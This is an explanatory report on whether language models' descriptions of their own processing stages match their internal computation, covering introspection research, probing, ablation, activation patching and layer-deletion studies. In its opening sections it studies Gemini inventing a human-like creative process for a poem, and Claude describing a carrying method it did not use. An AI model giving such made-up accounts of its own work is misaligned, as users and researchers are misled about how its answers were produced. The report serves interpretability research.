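# Language models' descriptions of their own processing stages, and how they are tested against the computation

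## What a model claims when it describes its processing in stages

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. When a user asks one of them how it reached an answer, it often replies that it worked out what the question meant, recalled the relevant facts, checked them and then composed a reply. A model's description of its own processing as a series of stages is a pipeline account. The stages may correspond to separate steps in the computation, or they may be part of a plausible story that the model produced afterwards. A reader cannot tell which from the wording alone.

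In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini wrote six lines in rhyming couplets and then listed six steps: brainstorming, imagery, sound, theme, structure and rhyme, and revision. Under brainstorming it claimed to have "jotted down words and phrases", and under revision it wrote, "I read the poem aloud several times".

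Gemini 1.5 Pro could not read its output aloud before the user saw it, and it kept no private draft to revise. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the six steps Gemini described are "most likely a complete fabrication", modelled on what human writers say about their work. They present the exchange, from late 2024, as a representative sample and do not estimate how often Gemini invents steps. The claim about reading aloud is easy to dismiss, but some of the other steps are harder to judge because something inside the program might loosely correspond to them. Identifying what that could be requires knowing roughly what the program does.

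### How a transformer produces a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token in the text so far as a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long, and revises these vectors in a series of layers, often several dozen. After the last layer, it uses the last token's vector to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. One run from input tokens to prediction is called a forward pass. The software then picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so writing six lines about elephants takes several dozen forward passes.

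Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions by giving each token a weighted mixture of information from that token and earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the result at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the position's vector instead of overwriting it. If x is the vector that enters a layer at some position, the standard design, apart from some rescaling, computes a = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions) and then passes on a + MLP(a). The vector is therefore a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to, which researchers call the residual stream.

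In a transformer, layer 30 can still read what layer 3 wrote, unless a layer in between has cancelled it, and several computations can run side by side in the same layers. This differs from an ordinary pipeline such as an assembly line, where each station receives only what the previous one delivered.

The design also doesn't assign any layer a job, such as "parser" or "fact checker". The layers share one structure and differ only in the numbers set by training, so any division of labour has to be learned. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) tracks how such a division forms in a transformer trained on artificial text whose statistics the researchers control completely. Early in training, the network relies on which two or three tokens tend to occur together, and only its first layers are active. The middle layers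 gradually come to hold the most deeply hidden information about the text, while the second half of the stack refines the prediction. The researchers grant that this scheme does not account for all of language processing, and a large model trained on internet text may well organise itself differently. Still, the result shows that functional stages can arise in a uniform stack without anyone designing them.

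### Three meanings of "stage"

The word "stage" can refer to quite different things in a language model. Suppose a user asks which year followed the fall of the Berlin Wall, and the model answers 1990.

Some writers use "stage" for a layer or a block of neighbouring layers. Anthropic, for example, refers to "multiple internal stages called layers" in a 2026 account of a technique for reading a model's internal activity. In this sense, saying that the model recalled the date first means that recall happened in earlier layers than the next step did.

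"Stage" can also mean an intermediate result. For example, the network may represent the year 1989 partway through the forward pass, and later computation may turn it into 1990. In this sense, the later computation must depend on the earlier result. The depth at which the result appears matters much less, and the same layers may also compute other things.

Finally, a stage can be a step in written reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. "The Wall fell in 1989" would then be an actual sentence, whose tokens later forward passes process like any other text.

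Suppose the model then writes, "I recalled the date and then added one." If the network represented 1989 and used it, the explanation is right about the intermediate result, even if retrieval and addition overlapped in the same layers. If the model had instead memorised 1990 as the answer to that question, the explanation is false, although the answer is correct. A reader who takes the explanation to describe written working can check it against the transcript, and on that reading it is false if the model wrote nothing before answering.

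Gemini 1.5 Pro's account of writing the elephant poem can be divided into stages in a similar way. Comșa and Shanahan suggest, as a highly charitable reading, that "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" could refer to activity, perhaps in early layers, that represents features of elephants. The choice of rhyme scheme could refer to the first couplet's effect on later ones, since each new line depends on the text already written. Minor adjustments "until it felt right" might describe a model that reasons in writing before it replies, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was not such a model.

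A claimed stage can be tested inside the network only if it has a distinct function, later parts of the computation use its result, and an experimenter can alter it separately from the rest. "Recalled the date" could meet these conditions, but "created a sense of reverence" probably could not until someone specifies what it refers to in the network.

### Where the description comes from

After the last line of the poem, Gemini kept predicting tokens, and these formed its description of how it had written the poem. It had no log of the earlier forward passes to consult.

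Two things do carry over. Every later forward pass takes the poem itself as input, and through attention it can also read the internal vectors at earlier positions, in each layer as those vectors stood on entering that layer. So the forward passes that produced "I started by thinking about" could in principle draw on traces of the computation behind the opening line. Whether a model does this when it describes itself is a separate question, and Comșa and Shanahan mention a reason not to assume it does. Anyone can give a conversation's history to a different model, which will carry on as if it had taken part. If asked about its creative process, that second model would presumably describe one too, even though it hadn't written the poem.

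A self-description can draw on three sources. The most abundant is the human writing in training data about how people solve problems, compose poems and make decisions. Comșa and Shanahan regard imitation of such writing as by far the best explanation of the elephant account. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) proposes a similar origin for Claude's explanation of how it added two numbers. Claude described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do, but its internal computation used a different method.

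Models also learn from texts about transformers, including research papers and whatever their developers teach them about themselves. A description drawn from these texts will mention tokens and attention, so it sounds better informed than one about jotting things down. But it may be true of every transformer, and it may contain no information about how this model reached this answer.

The remaining source is access to the model's own activations, the only source specific to the particular run. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reports some evidence for this access. Claude models could sometimes detect and name a concept that he had inserted into their activations, though he stresses that they usually failed. He also warns that a correct detection may come with details the model has made up, so different clauses of one reply can draw on different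 sources.

### Accuracy and grounding

Lindsey separates two requirements for a model's report about itself, accuracy and grounding. A report is accurate if it correctly describes the model's internal state. It is grounded if it causally depends on that state, so that a different state would change the description accordingly. His example of an accurate but ungrounded report is a model describing itself as "a transformer-based language model". The description is true, but the model gives it because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture.

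*Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) gives a human parallel. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has read a popular psychology book may correctly guess that they are using it because they know that people generally do. To introspect, they would have to notice the heuristic at work in their own mind on that occasion.

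A pipeline account can also be accurate without being grounded. If the model in the Berlin Wall example did retrieve 1989 and add one, its explanation was accurate. But people would explain the answer that way too, and the model may have repeated the usual explanation. Testing this requires intervening inside the network to change the mechanism and checking whether the explanation changes with it. An account that fails on grounding is a confabulation, a plausible story about one's own processing that did not come from access to it, even if the story happens to be true.

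Morris and Plunkett argue that grounding matters even to a user who already has an accurate report, because a grounded report is more likely to stay accurate in unfamiliar circumstances. Stored self-knowledge is accurate only as long as the stored description matches how the model works, and training cannot supply a description for every situation.

Researchers disagree about which causal routes should count as introspection. In a second case, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and the model cannot read it directly. At a low setting, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains and answered "HIGH".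 Gemini did not always judge correctly, and they did not measure how often it did. Comșa and Shanahan still count these reports as a minimal form of introspection, because the setting shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the verdict.

Lindsey's definition would exclude descriptions that a model infers from its own output, because he adds a requirement of internality, which means that the state must not influence the report through text the model has already produced. His fourth requirement is that the model must represent the state as its own before putting it into words. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts all of his requirements. The stricter rule seems more useful for descriptions of processing in stages, since a careful reader could infer from the output whatever the model infers from it.

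Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, turns that thought into a test (the printed year looks like an error, since the post discusses work from late 2025). The model must explain itself better than a second model could with the same resources and the same access to the first model's inputs and outputs. Causation must also run both ways, so that changing what the model says about itself changes how it behaves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) doubts that an advantage over outsiders proves much. It argues that a model explaining its own activations already works in the right internal format, while another model has to learn to translate them. The paper attributes the advantage to this feature of the architecture rather than to a special faculty of introspection.

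### A human precedent

Psychologists found the same problem in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one study, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether it had affected their choice, virtually everyone said it had not.

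Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from general theories about causes. People who are asked why they chose a pair of stockings look for a plausible cause, and the quality of the fabric is more plausible than the stockings' position on the table. When the real cause happens to be plausible, the same method gives a correct report. In terms of accuracy and grounding, Nisbett and Wilson held that even people's accurate reports about these processes are ungrounded.

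Their best support for that stronger claim comes from an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. A psychology professor among them said the idea came from picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the subjects credited the swinging cord. But Maier had shown some people a useless cue beforehand, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that cue and denied that the real one had helped. So the people who named the right cue may just have picked the most likely candidate.

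This evidence has limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. Maier used a single spatial puzzle. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations for their own studies largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, so we cannot infer from the results how often people are wrong in general. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual sceptical reading of the stockings case confuses the causes of a mental process with the process itself, and that a shopper may be wrong about what influenced a decision but still describe the process of deciding correctly. The same distinction applies to a language model, which might list its intermediate steps correctly but miss the feature of the prompt that determined the answer.

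When a shopper explains a decision by falling back on a common theory of human choice, the theory will often fit because the shopper is human. It is less likely to fit when a language model falls back on it to describe its own processing, since nobody built the network to work the way people do.

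## How a described pipeline is tested by intervention

Suppose a user asks a model when the Berlin Wall fell, and it replies, "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989." When asked how it found the answer, the model explains that it parsed the question, recalled the date, checked it and composed a sentence. The explanation mentions no layers or vectors, so researchers can't verify it just by inspecting the network. But they can test it by interfering with the computation, which should have some effects and not others if the four stages are real.

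### Four predictions

The result of each stage should exist somewhere inside the model. After parsing, the activations should hold the event and the property the user asked about. After recall, they should hold 1989.

Later stages should depend on the results of earlier ones. If an experimenter changes the requested property of the Berlin Wall from "year it fell" to "year it was built", the recall stage should supply 1961. If the model still outputs 1989, recall did not depend on whatever the experimenter changed.

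If a model recalls a date and then composes a sentence around it, an experimenter should be able to disturb each stage separately. Damage to recall should produce wrong dates in well-formed sentences, and damage to composition should produce garbled sentences with the right date. Neuropsychologists call this two-way pattern a double dissociation and look for it in patients with brain injuries. They want both halves because, if damage only makes dates wrong and leaves grammar intact, a single process may produce both, with dates being easier to disrupt.

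Finally, the stages together should account for the output. The described steps, applied to the values the stages hold in a particular run, should lead to the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. The model should also still give that answer if the experimenter disables everything the description leaves out.

| Stage | Result that should exist | Change the experimenter makes | Expected output |
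|---|---|---|---|
| Parse | Event: Berlin Wall. Property: year it fell | Property becomes "year it was built" | A sentence giving 1961 |
| Recall | 1989 | 1989 becomes 1969 | A sentence giving 1969, unless checking catches it |
| Check | A verdict on the recalled date | "Right" becomes "wrong" | The model revises or withholds the date |
| Compose | A plan for a full sentence | The plan becomes "number only" | "1989" |

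Checking is the hardest stage to test because it doesn't change the output when the date is already correct. Disabling the component thought to do the checking would then have no effect, whether or not it checks anything. The experimenter has to insert a wrong date and see whether the model corrects it. If it does, disabling that component should leave the wrong date in the output.

### Probes and ablations

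Researchers often start looking for a stage's result with a probe. They run the model on many questions, save the activations at one layer and token position, and label each set with the property the question asked about. Then they train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier does well on questions outside its training set, the property is present at that point in the network.

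*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry the information, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the part to get it wrong. A probe tests only the first condition, and even that result is doubtful if the probe is complex enough to memorise or compute the property itself. Researchers argued for years about how complex a probe may be and, according to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), never settled the matter.

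Ablation tests whether the model needs a component. The experimenter replaces the component's output and lets the rest of the forward pass continue. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many prompts, which keeps what the component contributes on every prompt and removes what is specific to this one. Resampling ablation replaces it with the component's output from a different prompt.

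The choice can change which components look important. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared zeroing with swapping in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. They measured Y, the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, and scored each component by

ST = E[(Y − Y′)²] / (2 Var(Y))

where Y′ is the preference after the intervention, E is the average over prompts and Var(Y) is the normal variation in Y. GPT-2 small completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When Guo and colleagues gave the first layer's MLP the output it had produced for "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" dropped from first to 95th place among the predicted tokens.

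On factual recall in general, zero ablation ranked this MLP ninth of 24 components, while the swap-based method ranked it first. The swap score was 2.31 times the zero score, so swapping in the wrong content did more damage than zeroing the MLP. An experimenter who only zeroed components could easily have overlooked this MLP.

Guo and colleagues also worked out which content the MLP carried. Each prompt combines a subject, such as Yahoo! Tech, with a relation, such as "is owned by". Swapping the first MLP's output scored 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both. The score fell to 0.081 when they shared a relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared a subject, so the MLP carried mostly the relation. The pattern reversed for attention in layer 9, where sharing the subject cut the score from 0.067 to 0.014 and sharing the relation made little difference.

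This looks rather like parsing followed by recall. The evidence is weaker than a full double dissociation, because Guo and colleagues showed that the two components carried different content but did not show that each supports a separate ability. The experiment also covers only the last token of short fill-in-the-blank prompts. Still, it shows that experiments can find a division of this kind without the model describing its own processing.

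The same experiment tested whether the late components depended on the early MLP's output. A vector that an early component writes to the residual stream could affect the model's output directly, without any later component using it. To check for this, Guo and colleagues swapped the early MLP's output while holding the late attention and MLP outputs at their undisturbed values. Holding those outputs fixed removed 82% of the swap's effect, so most of the effect had passed through the late components.

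### Patching one variable at a time

A resampling ablation replaces some of a model's activations with activations from another prompt to test whether this disrupts the answer. Activation patching uses the same operation, but the experimenter chooses the other prompt deliberately and predicts the new answer, which makes the test more informative. For example, an experimenter might run "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" and insert activations from "When was the Berlin Wall built?" at one layer and position at a time. Wherever the patch changes the answer from 1989 to 1961, the activations carry the difference between the two questions.

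Patching a whole vector often changes several things at once. If the vector encodes the event, the requested property and the language of the question, the experimenter may not know which one changed the answer. In this report, an interchange intervention replaces only the part of the vector that supposedly encodes one variable. Geiger and colleagues note that some researchers call interchange interventions "activation patching" or "resampling ablations".

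Finding the right part is difficult because networks rarely reserve particular neurons for a variable. The variable may instead correspond to a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. It multiplies the activation vector by a matrix R, usually a rotation, so that the variable ends up in a few known coordinates. In slightly different notation, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the swap as

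h′ = R⁻¹[(I − D) R h_base + D R h_source]

h_base is the vector in the run under test, and h_source is the vector from the other run. D keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero, while I − D does the opposite. The formula rotates both vectors, replaces the assigned coordinates of the base vector with those of the source, and rotates the result back.

To train R, the experimenter needs a proposed algorithm with named intermediate variables. For each pair of prompts, the algorithm gives the output that should follow if one variable took its value from the source prompt. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network's weights, so that the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's as often as possible. The experimenter then tests the match on prompt pairs that were not used in training.

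Geiger and colleagues report using this method successfully on a small network that determined whether two pairs of items had the same relation, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or differed in both. One obvious algorithm compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results. No group of individual neurons corresponded to either result, but the researchers found coordinates that did after rotating a hidden layer.

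### Causal abstraction

A pipeline account usually involves several variables and the connections between them. The theory of causal abstraction states what it would mean for the whole account to be right. Let A be the algorithm and N the network, and let τ be a map that translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's. A is a causal abstraction of N if, for every permitted intervention i,

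τ(Run(N after i)) = Run(A after ω(i))

where ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm. In words, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that.

This is much stricter than requiring the same answers, because two algorithms can agree on every ordinary question but respond differently when someone changes an intermediate value. Geiger and colleagues say that a network implements an algorithm when the equation holds after a suitable redescription of the network's activations, such as a rotation. Researchers disagree about which redescriptions are suitable.

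Real networks may match an algorithm only approximately, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). This is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

IIA = (1/n) Σₖ 1[N(bₖ; V ← sₖ) = A(bₖ; V ← sₖ)]

In the k-th of n tests, bₖ is the base input and sₖ is the source input. "V ← sₖ" means the variable V takes the value it would have had on the source input. The bracket is 1 if the network's most probable answer matches the algorithm's and 0 otherwise.

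### A worked example: 83 or 93

A model asked for 36+59 answers 95 and explains that 6 plus 9 makes 15, so it wrote the 5 and carried the 1. An idealised network might work in either of two ways.

If the explanation is accurate, a ones-digit step adds 6 and 9 and gets 15. It sends 5 to the output and a carry of 1 to the tens step, which adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The answer is 95.

Alternatively, the network has two parallel paths and never carries. One path estimates that the sum is about 92. The other uses only the 6 and the 9 to compute that the last digit is 5. The network then picks the number nearest 92 that ends in 5, which is again 95.

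Checking the answer cannot distinguish these accounts, so the experimenter uses an interchange intervention. The experimenter first runs the network on 21+42 and records the result of the ones-digit step, 1+2. The experimenter then runs the network on 36+59, replacing the result for 6+9 with the recorded one. Everything else stays the same, including the tens digits 3 and 5 and any estimate of the total.

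If the model carries, the ones digits now add up to 3, so there is no carry. The tens step adds 3 and 5 to get 8, and the answer is 83. If the model uses parallel paths, the last digit also becomes 3, but the estimate is still about 92, so the answer is 93, the nearest number ending in 3.

If the answer stays at 95, either the output did not depend on what the experimenter replaced, or something else made up for the change. An answer of 63, the sum of 21 and 42, would suggest that the swap copied the entire source computation. 41+52 would be a bad source prompt because its answer is 93, the same result the parallel account predicts, so the experimenter could not tell whether the swap had copied everything.

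Some swaps do not separate the accounts at all:

| Ones digits swapped in | Answer if the model carries | Answer if the paths are parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1+2 | 83 | 93 |
| 2+4 | 86 | 96 |
| 4+4 | 88 | 88 |
| 5+9 | 94 | 94 |
| 6+6 | 92 | 92 |

The two accounts predict the same answer for 5+9 and 6+6 because those sums keep the carry. They also predict the same answer for 4+4, which loses it, because 88 happens to be the number ending in 8 that is nearest 92. Suppose the network's answers match the last column in all five tests. The parallel account then has an IIA of 100%, but the carrying account still scores 3/5, or 60%, although the network never carries. Someone who tested only the carrying account might mistake that score for partial support.

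An answer of 83 would be evidence that the model's explanation is accurate. To test whether it is grounded, the experimenter would also ask the model to explain its answer after the swap, keeping the altered activations available to later forward passes. A grounded explanation should change too, perhaps by dropping the carry. If the explanation still includes "6 plus 9 makes 15, carry the 1", the model is more likely to be reciting the school method.

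Even if the explanation changes, it could be made up to fit the 83 that the model has already written. To check for this, the experimenter should also write 83 into the conversation as the model's answer, without changing the activations, and see whether the explanation changes in the same way.

### How an intervention can mislead

Backup components can mask the effect of removing a stage that the model normally uses. Suppose an experimenter zeroes the ones-digit step, but a later component reads 6 and 9 from earlier activations and adds them itself. The answer stays at 95, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the model did not use the original step. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) cite two earlier studies in which language models compensated for ablated components, and accept that a small drop in accuracy therefore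 does not prove a component unused. Experimenters can also ablate the suspected backups. If removing either component alone leaves the answer unchanged but removing both makes it wrong, each was compensating for the loss of the other.

An intervention can also put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps of individual coordinates will do this for almost any arrangement of natural activations. In their simplest case, the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one vector is at (r, 0) and another at (0, r), both on the disc's edge. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is √2 × r from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also found such states in practice with three common methods, including DAS.

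Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output is unchanged. But an unnatural activation can also trigger a pathway that is inactive in normal use, and the output may still match the prediction. In the addition example, a swap might produce 83 through such a pathway in a network that never carries in normal use. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem in a model with 7 billion parameters by adding a penalty during the training of the alignment, which kept the swapped vectors closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy on the predicted outputs. They present this as a first step, not a complete solution.

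A third danger is that researchers may decode a variable that the model does not use. Both accounts of 36+59 require the network to represent 6 and 9, so a probe might well detect whether they add up to more than 9, but this would not show that the network performs a carry. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) summarises the gaps between kinds of evidence as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". Even a change in the output after an intervention may not show that the model uses the variable, because a component may matter to every answer the model gives, and almost any foreign activation may shift the output a little.

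Eftekharizadeh therefore asks for a comparison, such as a direction fitted to scrambled labels, that removes the variable's identity and keeps the rest of the procedure as similar as possible. For the addition swap, an easy check is to swap in the ones-digit result from 16+29 while the model computes 36+59. Both sums have the ones digits 6 and 9, so the answer should stay at 95. If it changes, the swap affects more than the ones-digit step.

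### The dispute over flexible alignment maps

DAS normally looks for variables by rotating the activations, but a network might store some variables in ways that no rotation can isolate. More complicated maps might isolate them. However, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that allowing any reversible map makes the test uninformative, because under their assumptions every algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves it.

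The assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as all finite texts are, and every layer must preserve all the information about the input. At every layer, some setting of the activations must be able to produce each output. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must solve the task. Roughly speaking, each input then produces a unique pattern of activations. A sufficiently complicated map can use that pattern to look up what the algorithm would have computed, and then set the activations so that the network gives the required answer.

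Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments in which language models had to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Using a non-linear map, they reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. By the same reasoning, a researcher using a flexible enough map could find a "carry" in a network that cannot add.

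But those maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that they had partly memorised the names. The main reply to the theorem, from Geiger and colleagues, builds on this kind of failure. They accept the theorem, and even accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives an experimenter the promised control over the output. But they argue that such an implementation may explain nothing. A good explanation should predict what the system will do on unfamiliar inputs, and a contrived map probably won't.

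They also say that Sutter and colleagues found the contrived maps strikingly hard to learn. That seems overstated, because the non-linear maps came close to perfect IIA on two of the three algorithms tested on a small network. IIA stayed near 50% only on the third. The argument from generalisation is stronger, and Sutter and colleagues also say generalisation should play a crucial role.

Simple maps can also mislead, so allowing only those is not a sufficient precaution. *Parasite Features* recounts an earlier exchange about swaps that combine a direction with no effect on the network's output and a dormant direction that can change it. Makelov and colleagues called the results illusions. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable may partly overlap with directions that have no effect on later layers, so using those directions does not by itself invalidate a swap.

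*Parasite Features* describes a broader problem, in which a linear map links two unrelated directions in a model's activations. One direction distinguishes two kinds of input, and the other influences the output. Because of the link, a swap along the first direction also moves the activations along the second. Sutter and colleagues used this to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether a small model preferred a singular or a plural verb, although no competent model of English should choose verbs that way. They prove that such links are possible with linear maps in general, and with rotations under stricter conditions.

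Sutter and colleagues then looked for a carry in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. 18+11 has no carry, so replacing the carry in 27+64 with the value from 18+11 should lower the answer from 91 to 81. Using rotations alone, they could not find a variable that behaved like this. They found one using a rotation followed by a free linear adjustment of two coordinates, and it worked on sums outside the training set. But when they removed those two dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% normally. Removing random pairs left accuracy at about 99.1%.

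The swap controlled the tens digit through dimensions that the model barely needs in order to add. Testing more sums of the same kind would not have revealed this. The researchers found it through an ablation and a plot, which showed that the direction separating sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that moved the answer. They acknowledge that self-repair could still explain the small loss of accuracy after the ablation. The result also doesn't rule out carrying in Llama, which might represent the carry in a form that no linear map can isolate.

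## Deleting and swapping layers: which stages a transformer has

Sutter and colleagues looked for a carry in Llama 3.1 8B by trying to change one variable and leave everything else alone. Other researchers have intervened more crudely, removing a whole layer or running two layers in the wrong order. If "stage" means a block of layers, a model has stages only if layers at different depths do different jobs. These experiments can test whether they do, but not whether a model recalled a date before it composed a sentence.

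### The BERT pipeline

Older language software analysed a sentence in a fixed series of steps. It labelled nouns and verbs, worked out the grammar, then identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for these steps in BERT, an early Google transformer trained to fill in missing words. (NLP stands for natural language processing.)

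They trained probes for eight such tasks and located each task in two ways. In the first, the probe read a learned weighted mixture of all the layers. If sₗ is the weight on layer l, the average depth for that task is Σ l·sₗ. In the second, they gave the probe only the lowest layer, then added layers one at a time and recorded how much each one improved its score. Both methods gave roughly the classical order in the 24-layer BERT: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally shared reference. The 12-layer version gave the same general order.

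Individual sentences often departed from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. Once they had identified Toronto as the thing that got smoked, they relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team. A supposedly later step had apparently corrected an earlier one, which a fixed pipeline would not allow.

The two methods also pointed to different layers. Most of the improvement in scores came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. If so, a task's apparent depth depends partly on how many easy cases the test set contains. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) examined what else influences the apparent order, and in 2022 Niu, Lu and Penn turned the original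 title into a question, *Does BERT rediscover a classical NLP pipeline?* Tenney and colleagues also warned that probes do not show whether the model uses the information they find. Their results give the order in which information becomes readable, and BERT may not perform the steps in that order.

### Removing and reordering layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, intervened directly on the layers of 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2). The models had 12 to 48 layers and at most 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

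Let h be the vector entering a pair of neighbouring layers, and let F₁ and F₂ be what the two layers add to it. The three conditions then give these results:

- Normal order: h + F₁(h) + F₂(h + F₁(h))
- First layer deleted: h + F₂(h)
- Layers swapped: h + F₂(h) + F₁(h + F₂(h))

Swapping two neighbouring layers tests whether they depend on each other. Both layers still run, but each receives a different input. If neither depends much on the other's contribution, the result will be almost the same as in the normal order.

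Lad and colleagues tested both deleting and swapping at every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of varied text. Without retraining, the altered models gave the same most probable next token as the originals 72 to 95% of the time, whether or not that token was correct.

The range presumably describes the middle of the network, because deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model. The damaged models spread their probability over many words rather than getting stuck on one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, although GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deletion.

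The version that Lad and colleagues published in 2025 reports the same range, 72 to 95%. It renames the last of their four proposed stages from "residual sharpening" to "residual calibration". Its abstract also offers a "hypothesis" for interpreting the layers, a more cautious word that fits the evidence better than "framework", which a June 2025 preprint used.

### The four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues call the first stage detokenization. They propose that the early layers join the fragments of split words and names back together. In Pythia 2.8B, they found an attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer's attention) that moves information from the earlier fragments of a word to its last one. The head did not show this pattern on random tokens. They also found that attention concentrates on nearby tokens in early layers and spreads out in deeper ones.

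Lad and colleagues also count the fragility of the first layer as evidence, but this seems weaker. It shows that the rest of the network relies on that layer, but not what the layer does. They accept that removing it also puts the rest of the network in an unnatural state.

In the second stage, feature engineering, the middle layers build representations of meaning. The researchers trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell, but even the peak was low, at not much more than 60% on a two-way choice. The researchers base their claim that factual knowledge is located in the middle layers on earlier studies that edited facts in models.

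Prediction ensembling begins around the midpoint of the network. The researchers tracked how the model's prediction of the next word changed across layers using the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and applies the network's final output step directly to the vector at an intermediate layer. The predictions stayed very uncertain through the first half of the network, then became steadily more definite. Neurons that promote particular tokens also start to appear around the midpoint and are densest at roughly 85% of the depth.

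"Ensembling" is the idea that many such neurons contribute jointly to a prediction. Lad and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 XL by probing 32 neurons for whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of token-promoting neurons predicted the ending better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's top prediction. This is good evidence that the information is spread across neurons, though it comes only from probing.

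The residual sharpening stage covers the last few layers, where neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them and MLP outputs grow larger. In a more direct test, the researchers ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the network made the final prediction more definite, while repeating an earlier block did so less.

A separate study, *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi et al., 2025), supports some kind of distinct late processing. It tested several open models, including Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, on multiple-choice questions, and found that their confidence kept changing in the upper layers after their accuracy had levelled off. It also found that perturbing a direction in the residual stream could bring the models' confidence closer to their accuracy without reducing accuracy. This is half of a double dissociation, since confidence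 changed while the ability to answer did not.

### Gradual refinement or real divisions

The middle layers tolerate deletion and swapping, which suggests that each layer of a transformer makes a small improvement to a running guess. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) give the fullest case for this view in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They argue that the logit lens often fails because layers represent the same information in somewhat different formats. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

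The tuned lens translates the vector h at each layer into the final layer's format, using Ah + b, and then decodes it into a prediction. Training chooses the matrix A and vector b to bring this prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. Predictions decoded this way tended to improve smoothly from layer to layer. A translation trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss, so neighbouring layers use similar formats.

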